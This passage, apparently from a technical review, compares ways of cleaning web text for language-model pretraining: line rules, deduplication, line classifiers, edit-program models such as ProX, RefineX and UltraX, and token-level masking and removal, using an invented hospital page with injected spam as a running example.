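Together, the three rules raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. They did better than C4's punctuation rule and removed less text. The individual rules scored within about 0.2 points of each other, too close to rank from two runs each.

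The change has a drawback for mixed pages. If only the three lines of gambling links on the hospital page lack a final full stop, 37 of its 40 lines (92.5%) have one. The page then easily passes the new rule and keeps the links, which the old rule would have deleted. This may be one reason Henriksson and colleagues still found promotional or spam lines in FineWeb.

### The 5% rule

RefinedWeb's line rules came with a limit. If they removed more than 5% of a document, the pipeline dropped the whole document. FLUX has the same rule, and Gowtham and colleagues define it in words:

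ρ = (W_before − W_after) / W_before

Here W_before and W_after are the word counts before and after the line rules run. The pipeline drops the page if ρ exceeds 0.05.

Under this rule, a better detector can cause a page to be dropped when a weaker one would have left it partly cleaned. On the hospital page, a detector that found all the unwanted text would remove 100 of the 1,000 tokens, or 10%, and the rule would then drop the page along with its 900 tokens of good advice. The rule would also drop the page if the detector removed only the three gambling links, which make up 7% of it. But if the detector caught only two of the links, it would remove about 47 tokens, or 4.7%, and the page would stay in the training set with one gambling link and the comment.

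The rule is also more likely to discard short pages. A page that loses s tokens must have started with at least 20s tokens to be kept. The hospital page would need 1,400 tokens to be kept after losing the gambling links, and 2,000 after losing all the unwanted text.

FLUX's published counts fit this pattern. The 5% rule dropped 6.5 million pages, about 15% of those that reached it. These pages still contained 2.99 billion tokens after cleaning, more than twice as many as the line rules had removed. They averaged about 460 tokens, compared with 990 for the pages that were kept.

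Gowtham and colleagues justify the rule as protection against pages too contaminated to be useful for training. This is reasonable when the line rules look for buttons, counters and menus, because a page made up mostly of these is often a shop front or a list of links. It makes much less sense to apply the rule after a detector that finds spam added by an intruder to a good article.

It's unclear how much the rule helps or hurts. Gowtham and colleagues compared four versions of their pipeline by training one model with 530 million parameters on each:

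| Version | Tokens left (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Address and language filters only | 42.4 | 41.8 |
| With standard page-level filters | 23.4 | 44.2 |
| With five line rules, the 5% rule and another page filter added | 21.0 | 44.7 |
| With six more line rules, and without the bad-word filter | 27.2 | 45.5 |

They present the last version as evidence that cutting lines is better than dropping pages. But the 5% rule was introduced with two other changes, so its separate effect is unknown. The last step also combined two changes. Dropping the bad-word filter could explain most of the recovered text, since that kind of filter had removed 21% of C4's tokens. Each version was run only once, so some of the score differences may also be due to chance.

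### How repetition exposes a spam campaign

Extraction and line rules process one page at a time, so they have little evidence for identifying well-written spam. Suppose a marketer posts the hospital page's drug comment on 5,000 websites. On any one of them, it looks like a patient's opinion, but a program that compares the pages will find the identical comment on all 5,000.

Comparing whole pages is not enough to find it. A common method is MinHash, which estimates how similar two documents are from their short word sequences. FineWeb's version takes every five-word sequence in a document and converts it to a number with each of 112 different functions. It keeps the smallest number from each function and sorts these 112 values into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values match in any group. If s is the share of their sequences that they have in common, the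 probability of a match is:

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

At these settings, MinHash has a 77% probability of matching two documents with a similarity of 75%. Two different 1,000-token pages that share the same 100 tokens of spam have a similarity of only about 5%, and the probability of matching them is less than one in a billion. MinHash can therefore find pages that consist almost entirely of the same text, but not a comment that many otherwise different pages share. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues found it good at catching placeholder SEO text that many websites repeat.

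Finding a repeated spam comment requires comparing units smaller than whole documents. A program can convert each line to a short code, count how many documents contain that code, and delete the repeated lines. Substring removal doesn't depend on line breaks, so it can also find spam inside a paragraph. RefinedWeb used a suffix array for this, a sorted index of every position in the text that puts repeated passages next to each other. The method ignores matches below a minimum length, so it might miss a 30-token comment.

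Developers often compare only part of the collection to save computation, which can hide a campaign. *LP Data Pipeline* (2024) describes removing duplicate lines within each web domain to get rid of boilerplate and recurring promotional phrases. If each of the 5,000 sites has the comment once, this method finds no duplicates. A more common method assigns lines to random buckets and removes duplicates within each bucket. With 100 buckets and one copy kept in each, about 100 copies of the comment will remain.

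Even a full comparison usually leaves one copy, although a model is much less likely to learn a claim from one copy than from 5,000. A marketer can also avoid exact matching by having a language model write each comment differently. A high count shows only that text is common, and a line such as "You will need:" appears on many honest pages.

### Why removing duplicates can make the data worse

FineWeb first used MinHash to remove duplicates across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest and working backwards. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest crawls because newer crawls contained similar pages. Models trained on 350 billion of the remaining 4 trillion tokens scored little better than models trained without duplicate removal, although the developers had expected that removing more duplicates would always help.

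To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a crawl from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the process had kept, and another on 171 billion tokens of the text it had removed, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. In the samples they read, the kept text contained more advertising, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

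A plausible explanation is that good pages stay online for years and other sites copy them, so they recur across crawls. A page of machine-generated keywords may appear in only one crawl. Removing everything that recurs would therefore remove much of the good text and keep the spam that appears only once. Penedo and colleagues then removed duplicates within each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better scores.

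Starting from these 20 trillion tokens, they tried four lighter ways of removing duplicates across all the crawls.

| What the method keeps | Tokens removed | Tokens left (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| One page per web address | 71.5% | 5.6 |
| One copy of each line | 77.8% | 4.4 |
| One copy of each line of ten or more words, then only pages with at least three sentences | 85% | 2.9 |
| One copy of each run of three lines | 80.9% | 3.7 |

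All four gave worse models than leaving the remaining duplicates in place. The tests used 350 billion training tokens because a small sample of a huge collection contains few duplicates. In a simulation with 100 identical crawls, almost every document in a sample of 1 billion tokens was unique, even though the full collection contained each one 100 times.

Line-level duplicate removal also leaves holes in the pages. If the heading "Ingredients" appears on a million recipes, one randomly chosen recipe keeps it and the others lose it.

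### Keeping repeated lines that belong to the text

Park and colleagues developed a method that also considers a line's neighbours. They sort the lines of an English document into three classes by counting how many of about 20 million documents contain each line. A unique line appears in one document, a repeated line in 2 to 1,000, and a very common line in more than 1,000. They then keep:

- runs of at least two unique lines;
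- any number of repeated lines between runs of unique lines;
- up to three repeated or very common lines in any mix between runs of unique lines.

The method keeps a passage only if it begins and ends with at least two unique lines. It deletes a unique line that stands alone, because such lines were usually irrelevant in the pages examined. It changes C4's punctuation rule in a similar way, keeping up to three lines without final punctuation if they are between lines that have it.

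They tested both methods on WET text with models of 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained twice per setting on 30 billion tokens. SQuAD tests a model's ability to answer questions about a passage.

| Filtering of the English data | Tokens left (trillions) | SQuAD | Average of seven other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 7.3 | 46.6 |
| Plain duplicate-line removal | 20.6 | 0.1 | 51.3 |
| The same, plus the plain punctuation rule | 12.9 | 0.0 | 48.4 |
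| Pattern-aware duplicate-line removal | 18.7 | 14.9 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus the pattern-aware punctuation rule | 13.2 | 12.5 | 53.2 |

Plain duplicate-line removal improved results on the seven multiple-choice tests but left the model almost unable to answer questions about a passage. The pattern-aware version improved results on both, although it kept fewer tokens. An ablation using only multiple-choice tests would have missed most of the difference between the two versions.

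The Korean results were less clear. Plain duplicate-line removal raised the score on a similar question-answering test from 0.2 to 6.5, but adding the plain punctuation rule lowered it to 0.1. Pattern-aware duplicate removal scored 7.9 alone and 3.9 with the pattern-aware punctuation rule added. Even this gentler punctuation rule hurt question answering in both languages.

FineWeb's developers found that removing duplicate lines made their models worse, while Park and colleagues found that even the plain method raised the average score. The results probably differ because the starting text did. WET files are full of menus and notices, and nearly 80% of the English lines that Park and colleagues counted appeared in more than 26 documents. Removing duplicates from WET text therefore deletes much of what an extractor would delete. FineWeb's text had already gone through trafilatura and several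 filters, so more of its remaining repeated lines were probably worth keeping. Park and colleagues did not test their method on text that had already been cleaned in this way.

Their pattern-aware method could also keep spam that plain duplicate removal would delete. Suppose the three gambling lines on the hospital page also appear on 5,000 other pages in the collection. If they are in the middle of the advice, the method keeps them, because it allows up to three very common lines between runs of unique ones. If there were a fourth, it would delete all four. If the campaign covered only 500 pages, the lines would count as repeated rather than very common, and any number of them could stay. If the lines were at the bottom of the page, with no unique lines after them, the method would delete them in every case.

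## Line classifiers and models that edit each page

Fixed rules miss unwanted lines that look like ordinary sentences, so some developers use trained models to find them. A line classifier scores every line, and the pipeline deletes those with low scores. An editing model instead writes an edit program for each page, a short list of commands that delete or change particular lines or strings. Both methods depend on a larger language model to label or clean the sample pages used to train the smaller model.

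### How FinerWeb-10BT labels lines

FinerWeb-10BT is a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb with a quality score for every line. To build it, Henriksson and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label the lines of 20,000 pages. The model received up to 15 consecutive lines at a time. It marked each line as clean or described the problem in a few words, reusing an earlier description or writing a new one.

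This produced 547 descriptions, 142 of which the model had used only once. Many lines with rare descriptions were fine, so the researchers relabelled them as clean. They also relabelled lines as clean when most of the sampled lines with the same description were good. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, sorted the remaining 382 descriptions into eight groups, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand.

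| Label | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 283,267 | 86.24% |
| Formatting, style and errors | 13,150 | 4.00% |
| Bibliographies and citations | 8,768 | 2.67% |
| Promotional text and spam | 7,339 | 2.23% |
| Contact details | 3,898 | 1.19% |
| Navigation and interface text | 3,327 | 1.01% |
| Technical data about the page or product | 3,298 | 1.00% |
| Legal and administrative text | 2,992 | 0.91% |
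| Offensive text | 2,433 | 0.74% |
| All lines | 328,472 | 100% |

The spam label covers a shop's own slogans as well as links inserted by an intruder, so it doesn't measure injected text alone. A filter that deletes all eight unwanted groups would also remove more reference lines than spam lines, which could affect what a model learns about sources.

Two people checked GPT-4o mini's labels on 726 lines. Their average agreement with the model on whether a line was clean was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were judging labels the model had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree.

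### A classifier that judges each line alone

Henriksson and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier based on DeBERTa-v3, a compact language model, because running GPT-4o mini on all 15 million pages would have cost much more. GPT-4o mini had labelled each line using the surrounding lines as context, but the classifier processes each line separately. It can learn that "best online slots no deposit" is spam, but it can't use the fact that the line is on a page about wound care.

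The comment on the invented hospital page is even harder to catch. One of the highest-scoring lines the researchers list appears to come from a product review and begins "I loved the way this shirt looked", so a friendly sentence about a drug brand would probably also score well.

On test lines, the classifier labelled 25% of the promotional text and spam as clean, so a filter based on its labels would catch about three quarters of this text. The classifier put 55% in the right group and most of the remaining 20% in another unwanted group. It also labelled about 9% of clean lines as unwanted.

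That 9% matters because clean lines are almost 39 times as common as spam. Of 10,000 lines with the mix shown above, 223 would be promotional text or spam and 8,624 would be clean. The classifier would catch about 167 of the spam lines and flag about 776 clean ones, or more than four clean lines for every spam line caught. It would also catch many menus, notices and other unwanted lines, but only a little over half of all the lines it flagged would be unwanted.

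Henriksson and colleagues report a precision of 88% for clean lines, but the same error rates would give about 96% on text that is 86% clean. The 88% figure fits a test set in which only about two thirds of the lines were clean, so the published scores may not describe ordinary FineWeb text very well. A larger version of DeBERTa-v3 did no better, so the labels or the missing context may be limiting performance, rather than the size of the classifier.

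### The GPT-2 training test

For the training test, the researchers ignored the groups and used only the estimated probability that a line was clean. Deleting lines below 0.5 removed 8% of the data, and deleting lines below 0.9 removed 25%. GPT-4o mini had labelled only 14% of lines as unwanted, so the stricter filter must have deleted many lines that GPT-4o mini would have called clean.

They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on the original sample and on both filtered versions, with five runs each. Every run lasted 18,994 steps, enough for one pass over the original sample, so the runs on filtered text repeated some of that text. Models trained on either filtered version reached the best HellaSwag score of those trained on the original about 6,000 steps sooner, or in roughly a third fewer steps. The stricter filter did only slightly better than the lenient one.

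The size of the final gain is unclear. Henriksson and colleagues report "0.1 points", but accuracy on their chart ranges only from 0.24 to 0.31, so the gain can't be 0.1 on that scale. A gain of 0.1 percentage points seems too small for such a large reduction in steps. They probably meant 0.01, or one percentage point.

The researchers also didn't test deleting the same share of lines at random, a comparison they mention as future work. Deleting any lines makes pages shorter, so each training step covers more pages, and this alone might change the score. Random deletion would probably do worse than the classifier because it leaves gaps in good passages, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right lines.

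HellaSwag also favours this filter, because it uses short everyday texts and the classifier scores complete everyday sentences highest. Park and colleagues found that plain duplicate-line removal harmed reading comprehension, but Henriksson and colleagues did not test whether deleting lines with their filter did too.

### ProX

A language model could clean a page by rewriting it, but it would have to generate about as many tokens as the page contains, and it might change the wording. If the model instead writes a program of edits, it needs only a few tokens for each deletion. *Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this idea in ProX, a system that filters whole pages and then edits the ones that remain.

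For the page filter, Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored about 51,000 sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and for clean formatting. ProX keeps a page if its educational score is at least 3, or if its educational score is 2 and its formatting score is at least 4. A small model trained on these decisions outputs either `keep_doc()` or `drop_doc()` for each new page.

To train the editor, the researchers had Llama 3 write edit programs for pages that had passed the filter, using separate prompts for menus at the top of a page, buttons and links, and footers. They collected about 57,000 examples and trained another small model on most of them. This model processes a page in chunks and has three commands. `remove_lines` deletes a range of lines, `normalize` replaces one string with another, and `keep_chunk` leaves the chunk unchanged. An ordinary Python program carries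 out the commands.

The order of these stages is a problem for mixed pages. Suppose the hospital page gets an educational score of 2. The casino links could lower its formatting score from 4 to 3, and ProX would then presumably drop the page before the editor could remove the links.

### RefineX

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RefineX*, argue that even a strong model often makes mistakes when it has to decide what to change and write correct commands at the same time. In their system, the strong model only cleans the text, and ordinary software works out the commands:

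1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, produces cleaned versions of about 5 million pages.
2. A program finds the smallest set of insertions, replacements and deletions that turns each original page into its cleaned version.
3. It discards the insertions and replacements, because these often come from the model's own preferences about style. It also discards whole examples with very long insertions or replacements, or with very short deletions.
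4. The remaining deletions become commands, which gives about 2 million training examples.
5. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters learns to write the commands for new pages.

The small model can delete lines, delete a string within a line, or keep everything. If the string occurs more than once on the line, the software skips the deletion because the command doesn't specify which copy to remove.

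A system that can only delete text adds no words of its own. When Bi and colleagues had the large model rewrite pages directly, it added 5.5 to 19.3 new words per 1,000 tokens, depending on page quality, although its instructions allowed only deletions. ProX's editor added at most 0.32 per 1,000.

### UltraX

*UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also starts with cleaned pages, but it keeps some of the insertions and replacements. Google's Gemini 3 Flash first adapts the cleaning prompt to each dataset by scoring the results and revising the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 then cleans about 2 million sample pages with the adapted prompts. The FineWeb prompt forbids adding or changing words, even to correct grammar.

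Software then matches lines of the original with lines of the cleaned version. The matching score weights a line's content at 0.6, its neighbours at 0.2 and its position at 0.2. The software records unmatched original lines as deletions and unmatched new lines as insertions. When two matched lines differ, it records a string replacement with enough surrounding text to make the location unique.

Zhao and colleagues discard examples with 20 or more commands or any very long replacement or insertion. They train a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on the remaining 1.62 million examples. To process a new page, the software numbers its lines, splits long pages into overlapping sections, and combines the commands for all sections into one program. It removes ambiguous replacements. If the model repeats itself suspiciously, the software leaves the page unchanged.

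| | ProX | RefineX | UltraX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model's output for editing | Commands | Cleaned page | Cleaned page |
| Examples for the editor | About 57,000 | About 2 million | About 1.62 million |
| Can delete lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can change text within a line | Replacement | Deletion only | Replacement |
| Can insert lines | No | No | Yes |
| Command for dropping a page | In a separate model | None | In the same model |

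### A program for the hospital page

Suppose the three gambling links are on lines 21 to 23 of the hospital page and the visitor's comment is on line 40. An ideal UltraX program would be:

```
remove_lines(21, 23)
remove_lines(40, 40)
```

Running it would leave all 36 lines of advice and their 900 tokens. If the intruder had put the words "best online slots" in the middle of a sentence on line 12, the program would also need a replacement:

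```
replace_str(12, ' best online slots', '')
```

UltraX would probably write only the first command. Its instructions list advertisements, "SEO stuffing" and the headers of comment sections as things to remove, but not the comments themselves, and the model is instructed to keep text when in doubt. The cleaned page would then have 37 lines and 930 tokens, including the recommendation of a drug brand.

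The software executes commands exactly as written, so a small mistake by the model, such as writing `remove_lines(20, 22)`, would delete a line of advice and leave one gambling link. An intruder could also scatter links across many separate lines. If removing them took 20 or more commands, the page would need a longer program than any in UltraX's training examples.

### What editing costs

Running both ProX stages on about 60 billion tokens took roughly 192 GPU hours. At the average page length in that collection, this is about 4 GPU hours per million pages. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, this costs about $8 per million pages, compared with less than five cents for the Olmo 3 rules.

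Having a large model clean every page would take far more compute. Bi and colleagues needed 12,480 GPU hours for about 5 million pages, or roughly 2,500 hours per million, although they used a different type of GPU.

Savings in training can make up for the extra computation. Zhou and colleagues calculate that with ProX, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the same score using 58% of the total computation. However, this saving comes from the page filter and the editor together.

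### Dropping pages, editing them, or both

All three studies trained models from scratch and averaged their scores on the same ten tests, which cover school science, commonsense reasoning and general knowledge. The table compares the two treatments. The document filter in every row is ProX's, while the editor is ProX's in the first row, RefineX in the second and UltraX in the third.

| Study and data | Neither | Document filter only | Editing only | Both |
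|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProX, on RedPajama-V2 | 42.1 | 43.5 | Not tested | 44.6 |
| RefineX, on RedPajama-V2 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 44.7 |
| UltraX, on FineWeb | 45.08 | 46.89 | 46.14 | 47.93 |

RedPajama-V2 is a large public collection of web text, filtered much more lightly than FineWeb. The ProX study used 750-million-parameter models and about 26 billion training tokens. It shows that editing helped after the document filter, but not what effect editing alone would have had.

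The RefineX study makes the missing comparison, with models of the same size and 20 billion training tokens. Editing alone raised the average by 1.3 points. The document filter's score of 42.0 is doubtful because its results are identical to those for a different set of filtering rules on nine of the ten tests, which suggests a copying error. If the true score was higher, editing added less than the 2.7 points the table implies.

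The UltraX study trained models with roughly 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Editing raised scores by 1.06 points on ordinary FineWeb and by 1.04 points on a version already filtered by document, so the gains from editing and document filtering seem to add up. If both had mostly removed the same bad text, editing should have helped less on the filtered version.

The document filter raised the ARC-Easy science score by almost 7 points but slightly lowered three of the commonsense scores, which is unsurprising because it selects pages for educational value. On ordinary FineWeb, UltraX raised all ten scores by smaller amounts.

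Zhao and colleagues also tested which UltraX commands matter. They ran the same editor on FineWeb but carried out only some types of command.

| Commands carried out | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.08 |
| Keep or drop the page | 45.22 |
| Keep or drop the page, and delete or insert lines | 45.35 |
| Keep or drop the page, and replace strings | 44.91 |
| All | 46.14 |

The 45.22 comes from a very lenient filter, so it doesn't show that dropping pages barely helps. UltraX drops a page only if it has no value at all, which was true of 2.9% of FineWeb's pages. ProX is much stricter and keeps only about 28% of FineWeb's tokens after both stages. The 46.89 in the earlier table is a better guide to what document filtering can do.

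### How far to trust the differences

Most of the differences between command sets are too small to interpret. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 questions for most tests and report no repeated training runs. For a score near 50%, the standard error from the choice of questions is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

Averaging ten tests reduces this to about 0.45 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.6 points if their mistakes are unrelated. The standard error is probably somewhat lower because the models presumably answered the same questions, but this doesn't account for random variation between training runs. The gap of 0.13 points between only dropping pages and also editing lines is far too small to show that line editing helped.

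Adding string replacements to the page decisions lowered the score by 0.31, but adding them to the page decisions and line edits raised it by 0.79. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the commands working better together. That's possible, since small repairs won't much improve a page that still has a large block of clutter, but chance could explain much of the difference.

UltraX's overall gain is more credible because it recurred in five datasets.

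| Dataset | Unedited | ProX editor | UltraX |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 45.08 | 45.05 | 46.14 |
| RedPajama-V2 | 43.09 | 43.47 | 43.98 |
| AICC | 41.63 | 42.15 | 42.43 |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 47.45 | 47.28 | 48.14 |
| FineWeb filtered by ProX | 46.89 | 47.19 | 47.93 |

The gains range from 0.69 to 1.06 points and average 0.9. Five gains of this size are unlikely to be pure chance, although the experiments aren't fully independent because they used the same editor and tests.

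In a comparison run by the developers of UltraX, a competing system, ProX's editor gained nothing on FineWeb and an average of only 0.2 points across the five datasets. Zhou and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.4 points on FineWeb, but they also used ProX's document filter, which may account for most of that gain. In the RefineX study, also by a competing group, ProX's editor gained 0.8 points on unfiltered RedPajama-V2.

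Zhao and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 grade the edited text of 80,000 FineWeb pages. UltraX averaged 9.60 out of 10 and ProX 9.17. This is weak evidence for UltraX because the same DeepSeek model had cleaned UltraX's training pages, so it may have given higher scores to edits like its own.

### Low-quality and high-quality pages

Editing seems to help most on pages that start out poor. Zhao and colleagues used a quality classifier to split their FineWeb sample into a high-quality group (21.5%) and a low-quality group (78.5%), then edited only one of the groups. The unedited sample scored 45.08.

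| Editor | Only low-quality pages edited | Only high-quality pages edited | All pages edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProX | 45.65 | 44.95 | 45.05 |
| UltraX | 45.59 | 45.36 | 46.14 |
| UltraX without written instructions | 45.82 | 44.77 | 45.73 |
| UltraX trained on more unchanged pages | 45.23 | 45.38 | 45.99 |

Three of the four editors did better on low-quality pages. The exception was the most conservative one, trained on data in which 60% of pages needed no change, compared with 14% for standard UltraX. Editors may do better on poor pages because there is more clutter to remove, while on a good page an aggressive editor is more likely to delete something useful.

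The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the low-quality group was almost four times as large as the high-quality group. Standard UltraX gained 0.51 points from editing the low-quality group and 0.28 from editing the high-quality group, so the gain per token was greater on the good pages. The ProX results are also somewhat inconsistent. Editing the low-quality pages gained 0.57 points and editing the high-quality pages lost 0.13, which sum to a gain of 0.44, but editing both lost 0.03. That mismatch of almost half a point is about the size expected from the earlier error estimate.

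Bi and colleagues found a similar pattern by comparing individual pages. They used a model to score 100,000 pages from each of five quality levels before and after RefineX edited them.

| Original score out of 5 | Pages whose score rose | Pages whose score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.2% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 4.58% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 4.86% |

Among pages that started at a score of 4, about one got worse for every three that improved. Some of this pattern comes from the scale, since these pages can rise by only one point and have further to fall. But the steep drop in improvements suggests that developers should use a more cautious editor on good pages.

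The hospital page would probably get a high quality score, which would put it in the group where editing helps least on average. But that average comes mostly from good pages with little to remove, so it is weak evidence about pages where an intruder has added spam.

### Mostly boilerplate

These studies mainly measured the removal of boilerplate. ProX's editor learned from examples of menus, buttons, links and footers. In FinerWeb-10BT, promotional text and spam made up only 16% of the lines labelled as unwanted. On FineWeb pages, 87% of UltraX's deletion commands covered three lines or fewer, and 45% were near the end of the page, where sites usually put footers and related links.

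The editors can probably remove obvious injected spam too, since a short block of casino links looks much like other advertising. But none of the studies reports how often they do so, or whether they also delete some of the surrounding advice. On ordinary commercial pages, ProX's editor sometimes deleted useful text and kept promotional text. On a page selling a pocket watch, for example, it deleted the technical specifications and kept an offer to engrave the case.

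The training tests don't fill this gap, because their scores combine the effects of removing menus, notices, advertising and spam. None of the studies removed only the spam from otherwise authoritative pages. Removing it could stop a model from repeating a false claim about a drug brand without visibly changing the model's average score on school science and commonsense questions.

Zhao and colleagues give one example of SEO spam, a page of search phrases about colours for children's bedrooms. UltraX deleted all of it, while ProX's editor left much of it. But the page contained nothing worth keeping, so a document-level filter could have removed it just as well.

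## Masking or removing single tokens

Line rules and edit programs delete text before training starts. A developer can also keep the page at its full length and change how training treats individual tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares two ways of doing this, loss masking and removal, with document-level filtering. The study aimed to keep medical knowledge rather than spam out of a model, so only some of its results are likely to apply to mixed pages.

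### How the two operations work

For each token in pretraining, the loss is a penalty that grows as the model's probability for that token falls. Loss masking multiplies each token's penalty by 1 or 0:

L = − Σ mᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the model gives it based on the tokens before it. The mask mᵢ is 1 for a wanted token and 0 for an unwanted one. Unwanted tokens add nothing to the loss, so training doesn't push the model to produce them, but the model can still use them as context for predicting later tokens.

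Removal uses the same mask and also replaces each unwanted token in the input with a special placeholder token:

L = − Σ mᵢ · log p(xᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

where cⱼ is the original token if it is wanted and the placeholder if it isn't.

On the invented hospital page, the gambling links take up 70 tokens on lines 21 to 23. With either operation, the model trains on the other 930 tokens. Under loss masking, the context for predicting the advice on line 24 still includes "best online slots", while removal replaces the links with 70 identical placeholders. Neither operation saves computing time, because the model still processes all 1,000 positions.

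Loss masking still lets the spam influence the model. The links are part of the context for predicting line 24, so training the model to predict that line can also change how it represents the links. Rathi and Radford expected a trade-off between masking and removal. Masking keeps the context coherent but may let the model learn something about the unwanted text, while removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

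### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

Masking and removing tokens both require a label for every token, and people can't label millions of tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, with only a few active for any one token. Many of these features match something a person can describe, such as references to health information.

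They used a published autoencoder for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and labelled a sample of text in four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrote a description of each of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features.
2. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the medical descriptions. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
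3. Software marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual (four standard deviations above their average).
4. It then marked any neighbouring token with some activity on a medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The last step extends a label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Running Gemma 2 on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a smaller classifier. It combines two language models with 224 million parameters each, one reading the text from left to right and the other from right to left. A linear classifier takes the internal representations of both as input. The words on either side of a token matter because "virus", for example, can belong to medicine or to computer security. The line classifier from FinerWeb-10BT, by contrast, uses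 no context beyond the line itself.

On test pages from the web, the token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. A document classifier built on the same pair of small models scored 0.941.

### Why the lower F1 score won

The document classifier has the higher F1, but token filtering gave better results. The two F1 scores measure different things, since a document classifier gets full credit for correctly labelling a page as medical even if half the page is about something else.

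That was in fact the typical case. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in them were medical according to the autoencoder labels. If dropping those documents had removed every medical token in the collection, the filter's precision, counted in tokens, would still have been only 50%. Its F1 would then be:

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

The real figure must be lower, because many medical tokens were in documents that the classifier kept. About 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% had a little medical text in a page about something else. As with the hospital page, keeping these documents whole leaves the medical text in, and dropping them loses everything else on the page.

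### What filtering did to medical knowledge

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Models of this size are too weak to show dangerous knowledge, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and biology as the related subject whose knowledge they wanted to preserve.

One experiment with 521-million-parameter models varied the threshold of both classifiers so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then measured the models' loss on medical and biology papers. For the same increase in loss on medical papers, token filtering consistently raised loss on biology papers less than document filtering did. This sweep is the most useful result for comparing the two methods because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

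They also expressed the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used with filtering / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

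The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. Each model trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the parameter count, and the largest model used only about 890 times as much computation as the smallest. The matching unfiltered model would apparently have been smaller than any in the main series, so the researchers would have had to extrapolate. This imprecision hardly affects the comparison, because 7,000 is so much larger than 30.

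In multiple-choice tests, the largest models trained with filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. When asked common health questions in an open format, the models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, but they still gave answers. For example, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism in adults.

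Removal worked better than masking. The researchers trained the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models further on medical papers until their medical loss matched the unfiltered model's. The model trained with masking needed only about a quarter as much medical text as the one trained with removal, probably because it had already learned something about medicine from text it never had to predict. Starting early also helped, since filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training.

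### A second set of measurements

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reimplemented token removal and compared it with document filtering on the same collection. It measured the models' loss on the correct answers to questions. The table shows how much each method raised that loss compared with no filtering.

| Parameters (millions) | Medicine, document filtering | Medicine, token removal | Biology, document filtering | Biology, token removal |
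|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

An increase of 0.72 means the typical probability of each token in the correct answer fell to about half of what it was, and an increase of 2.61 means it fell to about a fourteenth.

Token removal roughly doubled the damage to medicine, but also to biology. With both treatments, each point of medical loss came with between 0.24 and 0.35 points of biology loss, so token removal seems stronger rather than more precise.

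This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's sweep. Glarou and Jaggi tested document filtering at only one setting, which removed 20% of all tokens, and they set the token filter to 15% for the three smaller models and 20% for the largest. A document filter would have to remove much more text to lower performance on medicine as much as token removal did, and the harm to biology might then rise faster. But Glarou and Jaggi's results show that filtering with an accurate token classifier can still harm performance on a neighbouring subject.

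The main method in *DETER* goes further than removal by regularly training the model to give lower probabilities to the most clearly medical documents. For the largest model, recovering from this took about 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as recovering from document filtering, compared with about twice as much for token removal. The method would be risky on a mixed page, because the model would learn to avoid any good text that was mislabeled.

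### Refusals after filtering

A model that knows nothing about a subject might have difficulty learning when to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions.

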